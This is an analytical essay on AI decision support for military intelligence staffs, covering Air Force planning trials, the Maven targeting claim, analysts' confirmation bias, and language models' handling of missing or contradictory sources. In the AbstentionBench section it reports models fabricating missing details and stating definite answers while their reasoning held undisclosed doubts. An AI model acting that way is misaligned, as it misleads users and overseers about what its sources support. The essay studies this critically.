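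The most important measure of decision support is the quality of the plans people make with it. The second trial compared crews with and without AI, but its published accuracy figure is for the software, and the 97% in the third trial is also for machine-generated plans. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third trial, told Henley that some of the output amounted to "about 80% solutions" and was a good foundation. It would be useful to know how often she and her colleagues corrected the other 20%.

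Later trials have produced even fewer numbers. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in one exercise. The one closest to intelligence work analysed incoming information to identify and categorise what might be out there, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Capt. Adam Sochia said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier, but by then the team also had a week's practice. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes an organiser who saw a "remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of plans in the second week, but gives no figure for quality. The developers sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments, so the gain may also depend on having developers present.

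The Air Force held another DASH trial in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or accuracy figures for the trial. It quotes Ohlund as saying that the trials are "moving beyond simple, reactive scenarios" towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

### People may check worse when the tool is imperfect

Claude's remedy for flawed plans is to have a person check them. Whether that works depends on how well people check, which a group led by Mary Frame has studied in route planning. Frame, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* that when analysts plan routes for gathering intelligence, the difficulty depends on where the places of interest are and how tight the timing is.

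An experiment with a civilian version of the task, dispatching long-distance delivery trucks, gives reason for caution. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman had participants carry out a quality check in four scenarios where a simulated tool recommended where to send the trucks. The tool's accuracy ranged from 100% down to 40%. Participants trusted the less accurate tools less, but their checks were still significantly worse when the tool was imperfect. Frame and colleagues suspect anchoring, in which people stay too close to a proposed answer even though they doubt it.

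A simpler explanation for part of this result is that a checker only has to approve a perfect plan but has to find the fault in a flawed one, which is harder. Every scenario came with a tool, so the experiment can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. Still, a staff that adopts an imperfect tool will face this harder task, and it can't assume that healthy distrust is enough.

Participants who said they knew more about route planning and AI algorithms checked less accurately than the others. Self-reported experience is a poor measure of skill, so this may not apply to veteran analysts, but it is a reason to test how accurately they check. Frame and colleagues also varied how they explained the tool. Participants understood a short written explanation better than a flowchart or annotated tables. They also trusted the tool most when given the written explanation, which would be a drawback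 for a tool with 40% accuracy.

### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

The most impressive claim from a working headquarters concerns the Maven Smart System, whose image recognition helps staff identify targets and pass them to a commander more quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. With only 20 people, the corps reportedly performed about as well as a cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff to handle urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began in 2003.

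Kahn and colleagues did not measure this themselves but cite a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco of CSET on how the corps adopted the software. They mention accurate targeting but give no error rate for either cell.

The figures of 20 and 2,000 may also cover different kinds of people. The 2,000 covers the support staff behind the Iraq cell. If the 20 covers only the people who worked with Maven, it leaves out those who fly the drones, run the networks and maintain the software. Sensors and communications have also improved since 2003, so part of the saving would probably have come without AI. The two gains, each a hundredfold, may be the same gain stated in two ways, because 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

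Even so, a much smaller staff may well be able to handle as many targets with Maven as a large one did without it, and a headquarters with fewer people is harder for an enemy to find and hit. But that claim is about efficiency. So are the reports from the 2026 war against Iran, related by Kahn and colleagues, that Maven helped get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

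### What the trials add to the German result

The German soldiers with AI found more facts in 25 minutes than those without it. The American trials make it more plausible that this gain did not depend on one tool or one set of articles, because different software also completed far more work in a fixed time. They provide little evidence about the quality of people's judgements, because the staff college rated how closely one briefing resembled another and the Air Force published accuracy figures for the software alone.

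These results do cast further doubt on the idea that AI helps less as a task becomes more complex. The third Air Force trial was complicated, and the best tool had its largest published lead over people in that trial. The task was difficult because it required combining many known facts, such as the performance of different missiles and jammers, which people had read about shortly before and then forgot or misremembered. Ohlund explained to Breaking Defense that "the computer does not forget".

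The question of who released the gas at Khan Shaykhun is difficult in another way, because an analyst could remember everything in all 50 articles and still not know which government to believe. Nitzl and colleagues treated complexity and ambiguity together, but a tool could be excellent at handling complexity without helping to resolve ambiguity. The Air Force gave its planners data on weapons and targets that they could take as given, and the staff college did much the same with its scenario. As far as the published accounts show, nobody in these trials had to decide which of two conflicting reports was true.

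## How well do people judge scarce or contradictory reports?

Intelligence analysts usually recognise a report that contradicts their view, but in experiments they gave it less weight than a report that supported it. The best-known technique for correcting this has done little in tests. These findings provide a baseline for judging AI tools because they show how well people do without them. They also limit what an armed force can expect from the people who check the tools' output.

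### Confidence rose whichever route analysts had picked

In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) gave US Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked where the enemy would attack. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the design. Working in pairs, the analysts chose the most likely of three routes and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports and gave a new estimate after each round. In every round, three reports supported one of the two leading routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral.

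The reports therefore gave no reason to prefer one leading route over the other, but the analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route a pair had first picked. When they rated all 45 reports at the end, they gave significantly more weight to those that supported their choice. They usually recognized when a report contradicted their choice, but often treated it as neutral and sometimes as a deliberate deception.

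Growing confidence can be justified. Suppose a pair starts with 50% for the northern route, 30% for the central one and 20% for the southern one. Reports that point to the northern or central route are also evidence against the southern one. If the southern route falls to zero, the northern one rises to about 63%, even though the reports don't favour it over the central one. The ratings of individual reports are therefore better evidence of bias than the rise in confidence. Suspecting deception can also be reasonable, but the analysts were much readier to doubt reports that contradicted their beliefs, even though an enemy can just as easily plant reports that fit them.

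This pattern is called confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The standard explanation for it in intelligence work comes from *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, drew on experiments in which people looked at a blurred picture that gradually became sharper. Seeing the blurred version early made it harder to recognise the picture later, even when it was much clearer. Similarly, an analyst who follows a crisis from the first fragments forms an idea of what is happening and then interprets each new report to fit it. A colleague who joins later and sees all the reports at once may find it easier to notice that they don't fit.

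Tolcott thought much the same about his analysts. In a paper printed in Collyer (1992), *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*, he wrote that they seemed to have built a model of the enemy's plan and fitted the new information to it. In follow-up experiments he described, a short briefing about errors of judgement reduced the bias, as did displays that made clear how uncertain the positions of enemy units were. Analysts who could choose which items to ask about paid more attention to contrary evidence than those who simply received reports. That last result could be a warning to designers of AI tools, because software that preselects reports puts the analyst in the passive role.

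### Participants rarely misread evidence, but they weighed it unequally

Cheikes and colleagues, one of whom had also co-written the Army study, tested whether its result would hold in another complex case. Their 24 participants worked for a large research company, and 12 had been intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. The case was the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*. Participants divided 100 points among three possible causes: the crew had rammed the powder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided the points again after each round.

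The more points participants had given to a cause, the more strongly they tended to rate the next round's evidence in its favour. The correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants took evidence against a cause as evidence for it, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. They mostly agreed on whether a piece of evidence counted for or against a cause, and the bias was in how strongly they thought it did.

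The correlation may not mean that the first judgement influenced the later ones. Someone who knows a lot about guns might find the ramming theory convincing in every round, which would also produce a correlation. The main test also combined nine correlations from the same 24 people and counted them as 216 observations. These are not independent, so the published p-values understate the uncertainty.

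Heuer warned that expertise does not protect against bias and can even add false confidence. In the *Iowa* case, experience seems to have helped somewhat, as the correlation was 0.23 for the former analysts and 0.47 for the others. Experienced reviewers may be less biased than beginners, but it would be rash to assume they are unbiased.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

Heuer proposed a remedy called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Both the US government's handbook of analytic techniques and a British defence handbook include it. In outline, the analyst:

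1. lists every plausible explanation;
2. lists the evidence;
3. draws a matrix and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation;
4. sets aside evidence that fits all the explanations;
5. counts the inconsistent evidence against each explanation and prefers the one with the least;
6. checks whether the result depends on one or two doubtful reports;
7. notes what future observations would support or overturn the conclusion.

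The invented rocket attack on the fuel depot could produce this matrix:

| Evidence | The militia did it | The neighbouring army did it |
|---|---|---|
| Both own rockets of this calibre | Consistent | Consistent |
| Militia badges lay at the launch site | Consistent | Consistent, if planted |
| Informant 1: the militia's rocket crew was at the quarry | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Informant 2: the crew was across the river | Inconsistent | Consistent |
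| Satellite picture: the army's launchers were in their barracks | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| **Inconsistent items** | **1** | **2** |

Step 4 removes the first two rows. The badges are weaker evidence than they look, because the army could have left them. The militia then becomes the leading suspect, with one inconsistent item to the army's two. But if the launchers in the satellite picture of the barracks were decoys, each side has one. A rocket fragment with a serial number that matches one side's stocks would be useful future evidence.

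ACH requires the analyst to test every report against every explanation, which Tolcott's analysts failed to do fairly. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, raise several objections to it. The method doesn't define how inconsistent a report has to be to count. Its final step ignores supporting evidence, however strong. It also doesn't account for how likely each explanation was beforehand. If the neighbouring army had fired on the brigade every month for a year and the militia never had, an analyst should consider that, but the count would still be one against two.

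### ACH has done little for accuracy

In the *Iowa* experiment, half of the participants used ACH, but it didn't significantly reduce their tendency to stick with their first choice. Among people without analytic experience, the correlation between earlier confidence and later ratings was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the former analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. These subgroups had only five or seven members each, so even the larger difference needs confirmation. If it is real, ACH helps beginners more than the professionals for whom Heuer designed it.

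Dhami and colleagues ran a larger test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had about 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, received half a day's training in ACH. All had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as language, was in it. Unlike in real intelligence work, the information was complete and reliable, and the problem had a mathematically correct answer. The man had a 46% chance of being a Conda and a 31% chance of being a Dengo, although the Dengo were the largest tribe.

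| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Took the size of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

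ACH made the analysts more thorough in some ways, but no more accurate. Both groups scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that the method drew attention away from the size of the tribes. Another is that the trained analysts applied it inconsistently. Only one used the scoring rule the same way for all the evidence, and nine reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices.

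Five of the 25 followed the central rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. The experiment therefore shows how ACH works after half a day's training, not how well it could work if people followed it exactly. But an intelligence service has to rely on what its analysts actually do. Dhami and colleagues suggest that decision-support tools could reduce inconsistency by taking over some of the mental work. Software can apply the same scoring rule to every report, but if the rule leaves out something important, every score will leave it out too.

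The share of correct choices is also a crude measure, because someone who gave the Conda 40% and the Dengo 41% would count as wrong despite being almost right. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, looked at the probabilities that the same analysts had assigned. Those of the ACH group were slightly less accurate. They were also less coherent, meaning that they broke the rules of probability more (for example, by not adding up to 100%). However, statistically recalibrating the analysts' estimates afterwards and combining those of several people cut the error by 61%. An organisation could do this without AI if several analysts first judged the question separately.

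The tribe problem was tidier than real intelligence, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH on 227 people using evidence that varied in source reliability and content credibility, the two things that NATO evaluators rate. In Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020), *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, 191 law students read about a criminal suspect and could ask six of 24 questions. With or without ACH, they chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him. ACH therefore had little bias to correct, so this was a weak test of the method.

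In the published experiments, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has brought little or no overall benefit, and some results suggest harm. Parts of it may still be worth keeping, such as checking whether a conclusion depends on one doubtful report. But a force that requires analysts to fill in an ACH matrix before approving an AI assessment would be relying on a safeguard that has mostly failed to improve judgement.

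It is also unclear how common the bias is. In the British experiment, only four of the 20 untrained analysts whose method the researchers could trace relied on supporting evidence alone. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter by Whitesmith, combines earlier studies of how the order of information affects beliefs. It finds no compelling evidence that such effects, or confirmation bias, work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. It seems to matter how much people have to read, whether they must rely on memory, and whether they have to account for their judgement. Armed forces can change these conditions, perhaps more easily than how analysts think.

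### The machine that became less certain about a ship

Some take a US test described in 2020 as a sign that machines handle scarce evidence better than people. The test is known from a spoken account by Terry Busch, a technical director at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* reported his account. Four analysts and a machine had to determine whether a particular ship was in US waters. The analysts used four methods and the machine used two, and all five concluded that it was.

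The experimenters then took away the Automatic Identification System, a feed that tracks ships worldwide. That left mostly social media posts and other open sources that mentioned the ship's presence in the United States. According to Busch, both sides became less confident, but the machine's confidence fell more than the analysts' did. He thought the machine had done better, though he added that it was still confident it was "pretty right".

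That is plausible, because losing the best source should reduce confidence considerably. But the analysts were right to stay confident if the remaining posts included clear photographs of the ship in a US harbour. And if the same four people did both parts, they already knew from the tracking data where the ship was. Nextgov's report doesn't include either detail. Busch also credited "those responsible for doing the machine learning" for the caution, so it may have come partly from the developers' choices.

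One question cannot show who is better calibrated. Researchers can judge the calibration of weather forecasters because forecasters make many forecasts and the outcomes are soon known. Tolcott described research in which it rained close to 70% of the time when forecasters had given a 70% chance of rain.

The 2020 machine is also a poor guide to today's language models, which work differently and make their own mistakes with conflicting sources. Busch did not want to hand the work over to software. He said his agency had seen confirmation bias in large data sets and had seen a machine "retrain itself to error".

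### Three articles can be worth as little as one

Suppose a ship's tracking feed is gone and three news articles place the ship in a US port. How much does it matter if the articles are circular reporting, with all three relying on the same original source?

Bayes' theorem, the mathematical rule for updating a probability, gives the answer. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds before a report by how much likelier the report is if the claim is true than if it is false:

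new odds = old odds × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if it is false)

In this example, the odds that the ship is there start at 1:1, and each of the three articles is four times as likely to appear if the ship is there as if it is not. If the articles are independent, the analyst can multiply the odds by four for each one, which gives 64:1, a probability of 98%. If all three copy one report, only the first adds evidence, and the odds are 4:1, or 80%.

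Now an independent report of equal strength arrives that the ship is elsewhere, which divides the odds by four.

| The three articles | Odds after the articles | Odds after the contrary report |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64:1 (98%) | 16:1 (94%) |
| Equally likely to be independent or copied | 6.3:1 (86%) | 1.6:1 (61%) |
| All copied from one report | 4:1 (80%) | 1:1 (50%) |

On NATO's scale, the commander would hear "highly likely" in the first case and "even chance" in the last, although both judgments are based on the same four documents.

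The middle row is for an analyst who doesn't know whether the articles are copies. Calculating it requires actual probabilities, so this example assumes that a source reports the ship in 80% of cases when it is there and 20% when it isn't. If the ship isn't there, three independent sources would all report it in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but three copies would do so in 20%. If the articles are equally likely to be independent or copied, the average chance of three matching reports is 65.6% when the ship is there and 10.4% when it isn't, a ratio of 6.3. An even chance of copying therefore removes most of the apparent strength of three matching articles.

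Confirmation bias makes the error worse. An analyst who overlooks the copying and also dismisses the contrary report as neutral, as Tolcott's analysts often did, will remain 98% confident when the evidence supports only 50%. ACH does not protect against overlooking the copying, because three copied articles fill three rows of the matrix and count three times against the other explanation.

Computers have long been able to do this multiplication. In Collyer's volume, Tolcott describes BAUDI, an experimental US Army program tested in the early 1980s. For each new report, the analyst entered how likely it would be under each hypothesis, and the program updated the probabilities. Analysts who used it came closer to the mathematically correct results and distinguished better between likely and unlikely hypotheses than those without it. But they still had to estimate the likelihoods themselves.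 A copied article should be entered as equally likely under every hypothesis, so that the probabilities stay the same, but the analyst must first find out where the article came from.

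## What do AI systems do when sources are silent, ambiguous or contradictory?

Language models find most contradictions between documents when asked to look for them, but when asked for an answer or a report, they often make a definite statement even though the sources don't settle the matter. Newer models make some of these errors less often. These findings come mostly from tests on public text, such as news articles and web pages, so they may not hold for classified reports.

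### A related passage can become a false answer

Many AI tools that answer questions about a collection of documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Suppose the staff investigating the rocket attack on the fuel depot asks who supplied the militia's rockets, and no report contains the answer.

1. The system has already split the reports into passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
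2. It does the same with the question and picks the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. It gives the question and these passages to the language model.
4. The model writes an answer with references.

Some passage is always the closest match to a question, even when none answers it. If an analyst asks who supplied a militia with rockets, the closest match might be a report that a transport company supplied the militia with trucks. The model may then write that the company supplied the rockets and cite the genuine report. The German soldiers' tool failed its two trick questions in much the same way. Rejecting passages below a minimum similarity would help little in the rocket example, because the sentence about trucks closely resembles the question. The model has to abstain, which means stating that the sources do not answer the question.

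*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions that had no answer. Some of these were maths and science problems with everything deleted except the final question. The models identified almost all the unanswerable questions in one set and almost none in a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. They often invented the missing details and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning contained doubts, which a user who read only the answer would not have seen. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found signs inside reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable, although the models did not report this.

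These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models included older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and developers have since worked on the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different training method improved abstention, which suggests that better reasoning need not make models worse at abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model whose instructions state how much an "I don't know" is worth. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one earns nothing and abstaining earns 0.8, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. An intelligence staff could set a high value for abstaining on questions about a possible target and a low one when it only wants leads.

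A test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows progress among the newest systems. It uses factual questions, penalises wrong guesses and scores models from -100 to 100. A score of 0 means a model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. Only four of the first 40 models scored above 0, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33 in spring 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43.

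Much of this progress seems to come from greater knowledge. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which would fit the scale, the model got about 24% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. It would then have given a wrong answer to almost three in four of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The same calculation for GPT-5.5, from the spring, gives about six in seven.

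A model can avoid wrong answers by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of wrong answers in the test, at 1% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The test also supplies no documents, so it measures how often a model guesses from memory. An intelligence tool needs a separate test in which the documents cover the right subject but do not contain the answer.

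### Models find contradictions but may leave them out of reports

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can tell when documents disagree. For each claim, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to label every document as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant. A claim counted as a conflict if at least one document supported it and at least one contradicted it.

| Kind of conflict | Example | Conflicts found |
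|---|---|---|
| False facts inserted into documents (three sets) | When was the University of Warsaw founded? | 88–94% |
| Ambiguous questions | What is the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin? (figures from different years) | 84% |
| Differing opinions | Is infinite scrolling good web design? | 94% |

Overall, the model found 90% of the conflicts and raised a false alarm in about 2% of the cases without a conflict. Its true performance may be somewhat better, because faulty test labels caused 28 of the 50 errors the researchers examined. But the false alarm rate was 16% for the opinion questions.

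Writing a report was harder. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B contradictory documents on 100 controversial subjects and asked for three paragraphs on each, without mentioning that the documents disagreed. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in the finished reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and point out conflicts hardly changed this figure, which fell by about one percentage point for the two GPT models and rose by two for Qwen.

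The scoring may partly explain these results. A commander needs to read a sentence such as "One informant places the rocket crew at the quarry, while the other places it across the river." But the scoring software may split it into two claims, each of which another document contradicts. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened when they told the models to name their sources, and they call the results suggestive rather than conclusive. The experiment also tested small models on matters of opinion. It is a reason to check how a tool reports contradictions, but it can't show how often a leading model would fail to report one in a military briefing.

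Showing a model where its answer contradicts its sources may work better than giving it a general instruction. In another test by Liu and colleagues, models used web pages to answer questions about common misconceptions. Each model then looked for conflicts between its answer and the pages, and answered again. Where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found conflicts, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. GPT-4.1 Mini corrected 16 of 43 wrong answers and made 8 of 207 right answers wrong.

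Having the model check every claim against every document takes computing time. A briefing with 30 claims and 200 source reports would require 6,000 comparisons. That may be acceptable for an important assessment, but less so for every question an analyst types.

Documents can also contradict what the model learned in training. For example, a model may have learned that the neighbouring army keeps its rocket brigade in the north, while a new report places the brigade near the border. The report is probably right if the brigade has moved, and wrong if an enemy planted the report. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) criticises existing methods because they fix in advance which source to trust. Methods that favour the documents repeat any errors in them, and methods that favour the model's memory lose correct new information. One method adjusts to the size of the disagreement, but a large disagreement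 doesn't show which source is wrong.

As an alternative, the paper proposes checking how reliable the model's knowledge is for each fact and letting the user set how far to trust the documents. Intelligence staffs already have a basis for setting that trust, since evaluators rate sources and content separately. The reliability of the model's knowledge may be harder to establish. A model's knowledge is better for popular subjects than for obscure ones, and its training data will usually have contained little about a small militia and nothing about a secret deployment. Results for well-known people and places may therefore overestimate how useful a model's own knowledge is to an analyst.

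### Summaries can turn "maybe" into a fact

An informant says, "I think a truck left, maybe around two, but it was dark." A summary that reads "A truck left at about two" is shorter and easier to read but makes the account sound more certain than it was.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that when language models shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, conversational expressions of doubt tended to disappear. Formal expressions survived better and became more common in some summaries, though not by enough to make up for the loss. If the same is true of intelligence reports, summaries will distort informants' accounts and intercepted phone calls more than finished assessments, in which analysts express doubt in standard terms. This is only an inference, because spoken Japanese about medicine differs greatly from the language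 of a NATO report.

A summary can also widen a claim. If two of five captured soldiers say their unit was short of fuel, "the army is short of fuel" goes beyond the evidence, even though it contains no invented detail. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) tested for this error by checking whether a summary contained a general conclusion that was absent from the original. It treats this as a fault if the user asked only for a summary. An intelligence staff should apply the same standard, because the evaluator's credibility rating covers what the soldiers reported, not the broader claim.

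A dissenting analyst's view or a low source rating could disappear in the same way, but tests on videos and scientific papers can't show how often. Ratings are easy to protect because software can copy them unchanged next to the summary, so the model can't leave them out. Dissent is harder to protect because it is often written as an ordinary paragraph.

### A false report is harder to recognise if nobody contradicts it

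The table above includes documents into which researchers had inserted false facts. Gemini 3.5 Flash noticed most of the resulting contradictions, but an analyst would still need to work out which document was false. Noticing a contradiction also depends on having a true document in the collection. If an enemy plants militia badges at a launch site and every available report mentions them, there is no contradiction to find.

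Repetition can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After checking for conflicts, it changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative pages said chewing was illegal. This single example doesn't show how often models follow a misleading majority. Having a model rate the documents' trustworthiness first brought almost no improvement. The share of correct answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 85.03% to 85.19%.

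In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, a study of the 2026 war against Iran, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) also included copied stories. They gave five language models news coverage from 12 outlets as the war began. They removed articles with identical titles but deliberately kept agency stories that several outlets had carried, and treated each one as a separate article. By the last date, the collection had grown to 1,787 articles. Keeping the copies was realistic because analysts face the same clutter. But every model received them, so the study provides no way to measure how much they affected the answers.

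Analysts can use ordinary software to find texts with similar wording, so that they don't count copies as independent evidence. If three headquarters describe one informant's account in their own words, comparing wording won't help, and the software needs a record of who supplied the information. Classified databases may be better than news archives for this if they give each informant a number, but worse if staff have removed the number to protect the informant.

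### What a model's stated certainty is worth

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is reliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Leading models are much larger, but a unit that has to work without a network connection may depend on a small one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that changing a model's instructions does not consistently fix overconfidence.

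A different approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023 that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, does this in four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second program groups answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each one follows from the other, so "the militia fired" and "militia fighters launched the rockets" form one group.
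3. The method adds up the probability of the answers in each group.
4. It calculates how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here, p is the probability of one group, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. Suppose the model gives ten answers to the question of who fired the rockets. A simple version of the method uses each group's share of those answers as p.

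| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 militia | 0 |
| 6 militia, 3 neighbouring army, 1 unknown | 1.30 |
| 10 different answers | 3.32 |

A high score means the model might have answered differently on another try, while a low score shows only that its answers are consistent. If all the model's documents repeat one planted story, it may give the same false answer ten times and score 0. A high score can also be harmless. For example, "Which groups own rockets of this calibre?" may have two correct answers, and a model that names one group at a time will score high even though it is right each time. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) addresses such cases.

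Estimating uncertainty from the meanings of a model's possible answers can work better than relying on the confidence the model states. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compared the two approaches on professional texts and found the meaning-based estimates more accurate after calibration. The method also produced sets of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time, and in new cases they did so 94% of the time with one model and 90% with the other. Rewording the material made little difference, but changing the order of the evidence did. An analyst can check for this problem by shuffling the reports and asking again. Calibrating the method for intelligence work is harder because it requires past cases in which the staff knows the right answer.

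Even a well-calibrated tool makes false statements, including about three in ten of those it rates at 70% confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that confidence ratings prevent errors only if they affect what the model writes. A briefing tool could leave out weak statements or clearly mark them as weak.

### How well did models predict events in the Iran war?

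Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5 on 42 questions whose outcomes could be checked later. They chose 11 points between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and, at each one, gave the models only earlier news. The war began after the models' training data ended, so they could not have learned the outcomes in training.

On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude interpreted the same contradictory news differently. Reports described both a huge American military build-up and progress in talks with Iran. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to the talks and rated it more likely that Washington would prefer sanctions or diplomacy. Claude gave this a much lower probability, on the grounds that the build-up had made it hard for the United States to back down. Claude's assessment was closer to what happened, though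 the talks could have been genuine and still have failed.

For each question, the researchers measured the gap between the model's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. They subtracted the average gap from 1, so a perfect score is 1 and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.50.

| Questions about | Average score of the five models |
|---|---|
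| Energy supplies and shipping | 0.79 |
| The outbreak of the war | 0.74 |
| Escalation and the involvement of other countries | 0.67 |
| Iran's new leadership and signs of a ceasefire | 0.67 |
| **All questions** | **0.72** |

The models did better on questions where they could follow a chain of causes, such as from attacks on tankers to higher oil prices, than on questions where they had to interpret what leaders intended. This fits the distinction between complex and ambiguous problems, although each group contains only 7 to 13 questions. On 3 March, when nine countries were already involved, Claude scored 0.35 on three questions about further escalation, which is worse than if it had answered 50% each time. Some of the expected events may have happened after the researchers stopped counting, since they guaranteed only a week for each question.

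The overall score of 0.72, which Li and colleagues call "calibration consistency", does not measure calibration and can reward overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who answers 70% will score 0.58 on average, while one who answers 100% will score 0.70. GPT-5.4 had the lowest total, 0.63, which may partly reflect caution. The study includes no human forecasters for comparison.

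Later news may also have leaked into the study's material, which would have made some answers easier than they should have been. An answer by Claude quoted under 28 February discusses the appointment of Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, which the study's own timeline dates to 3 March. Alternatively, the researchers may have put the quotation under the wrong date.

Older models did badly in a broader test. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B could predict if deaths from armed conflict in 22 countries would rise to more than 130% of their recent level within a month. For seven countries that receive little news coverage, including Somalia and Myanmar, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but it happened in 53. GPT-4o never predicted escalation for Belarus, Iran, Israel or Poland, so it missed all five cases there, including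 Israel in October 2023.

A simple statistical formula did better than both models overall, but it used recent deaths and other figures from the conflict, while the models received only the name of the country and the period. When Nemkova added a three-month trend in the number of violent events, both models did worse overall. This result is more worrying because it suggests that supplying relevant data does not guarantee a better forecast. But the trend did not include the death figures the formula used, and newer models might use the data better.

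Specialised forecasting systems have since improved a great deal. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several were statistically indistinguishable in July 2026 from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Some of the test questions come from data on armed conflicts. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects to this comparison in *Not So Fast*.

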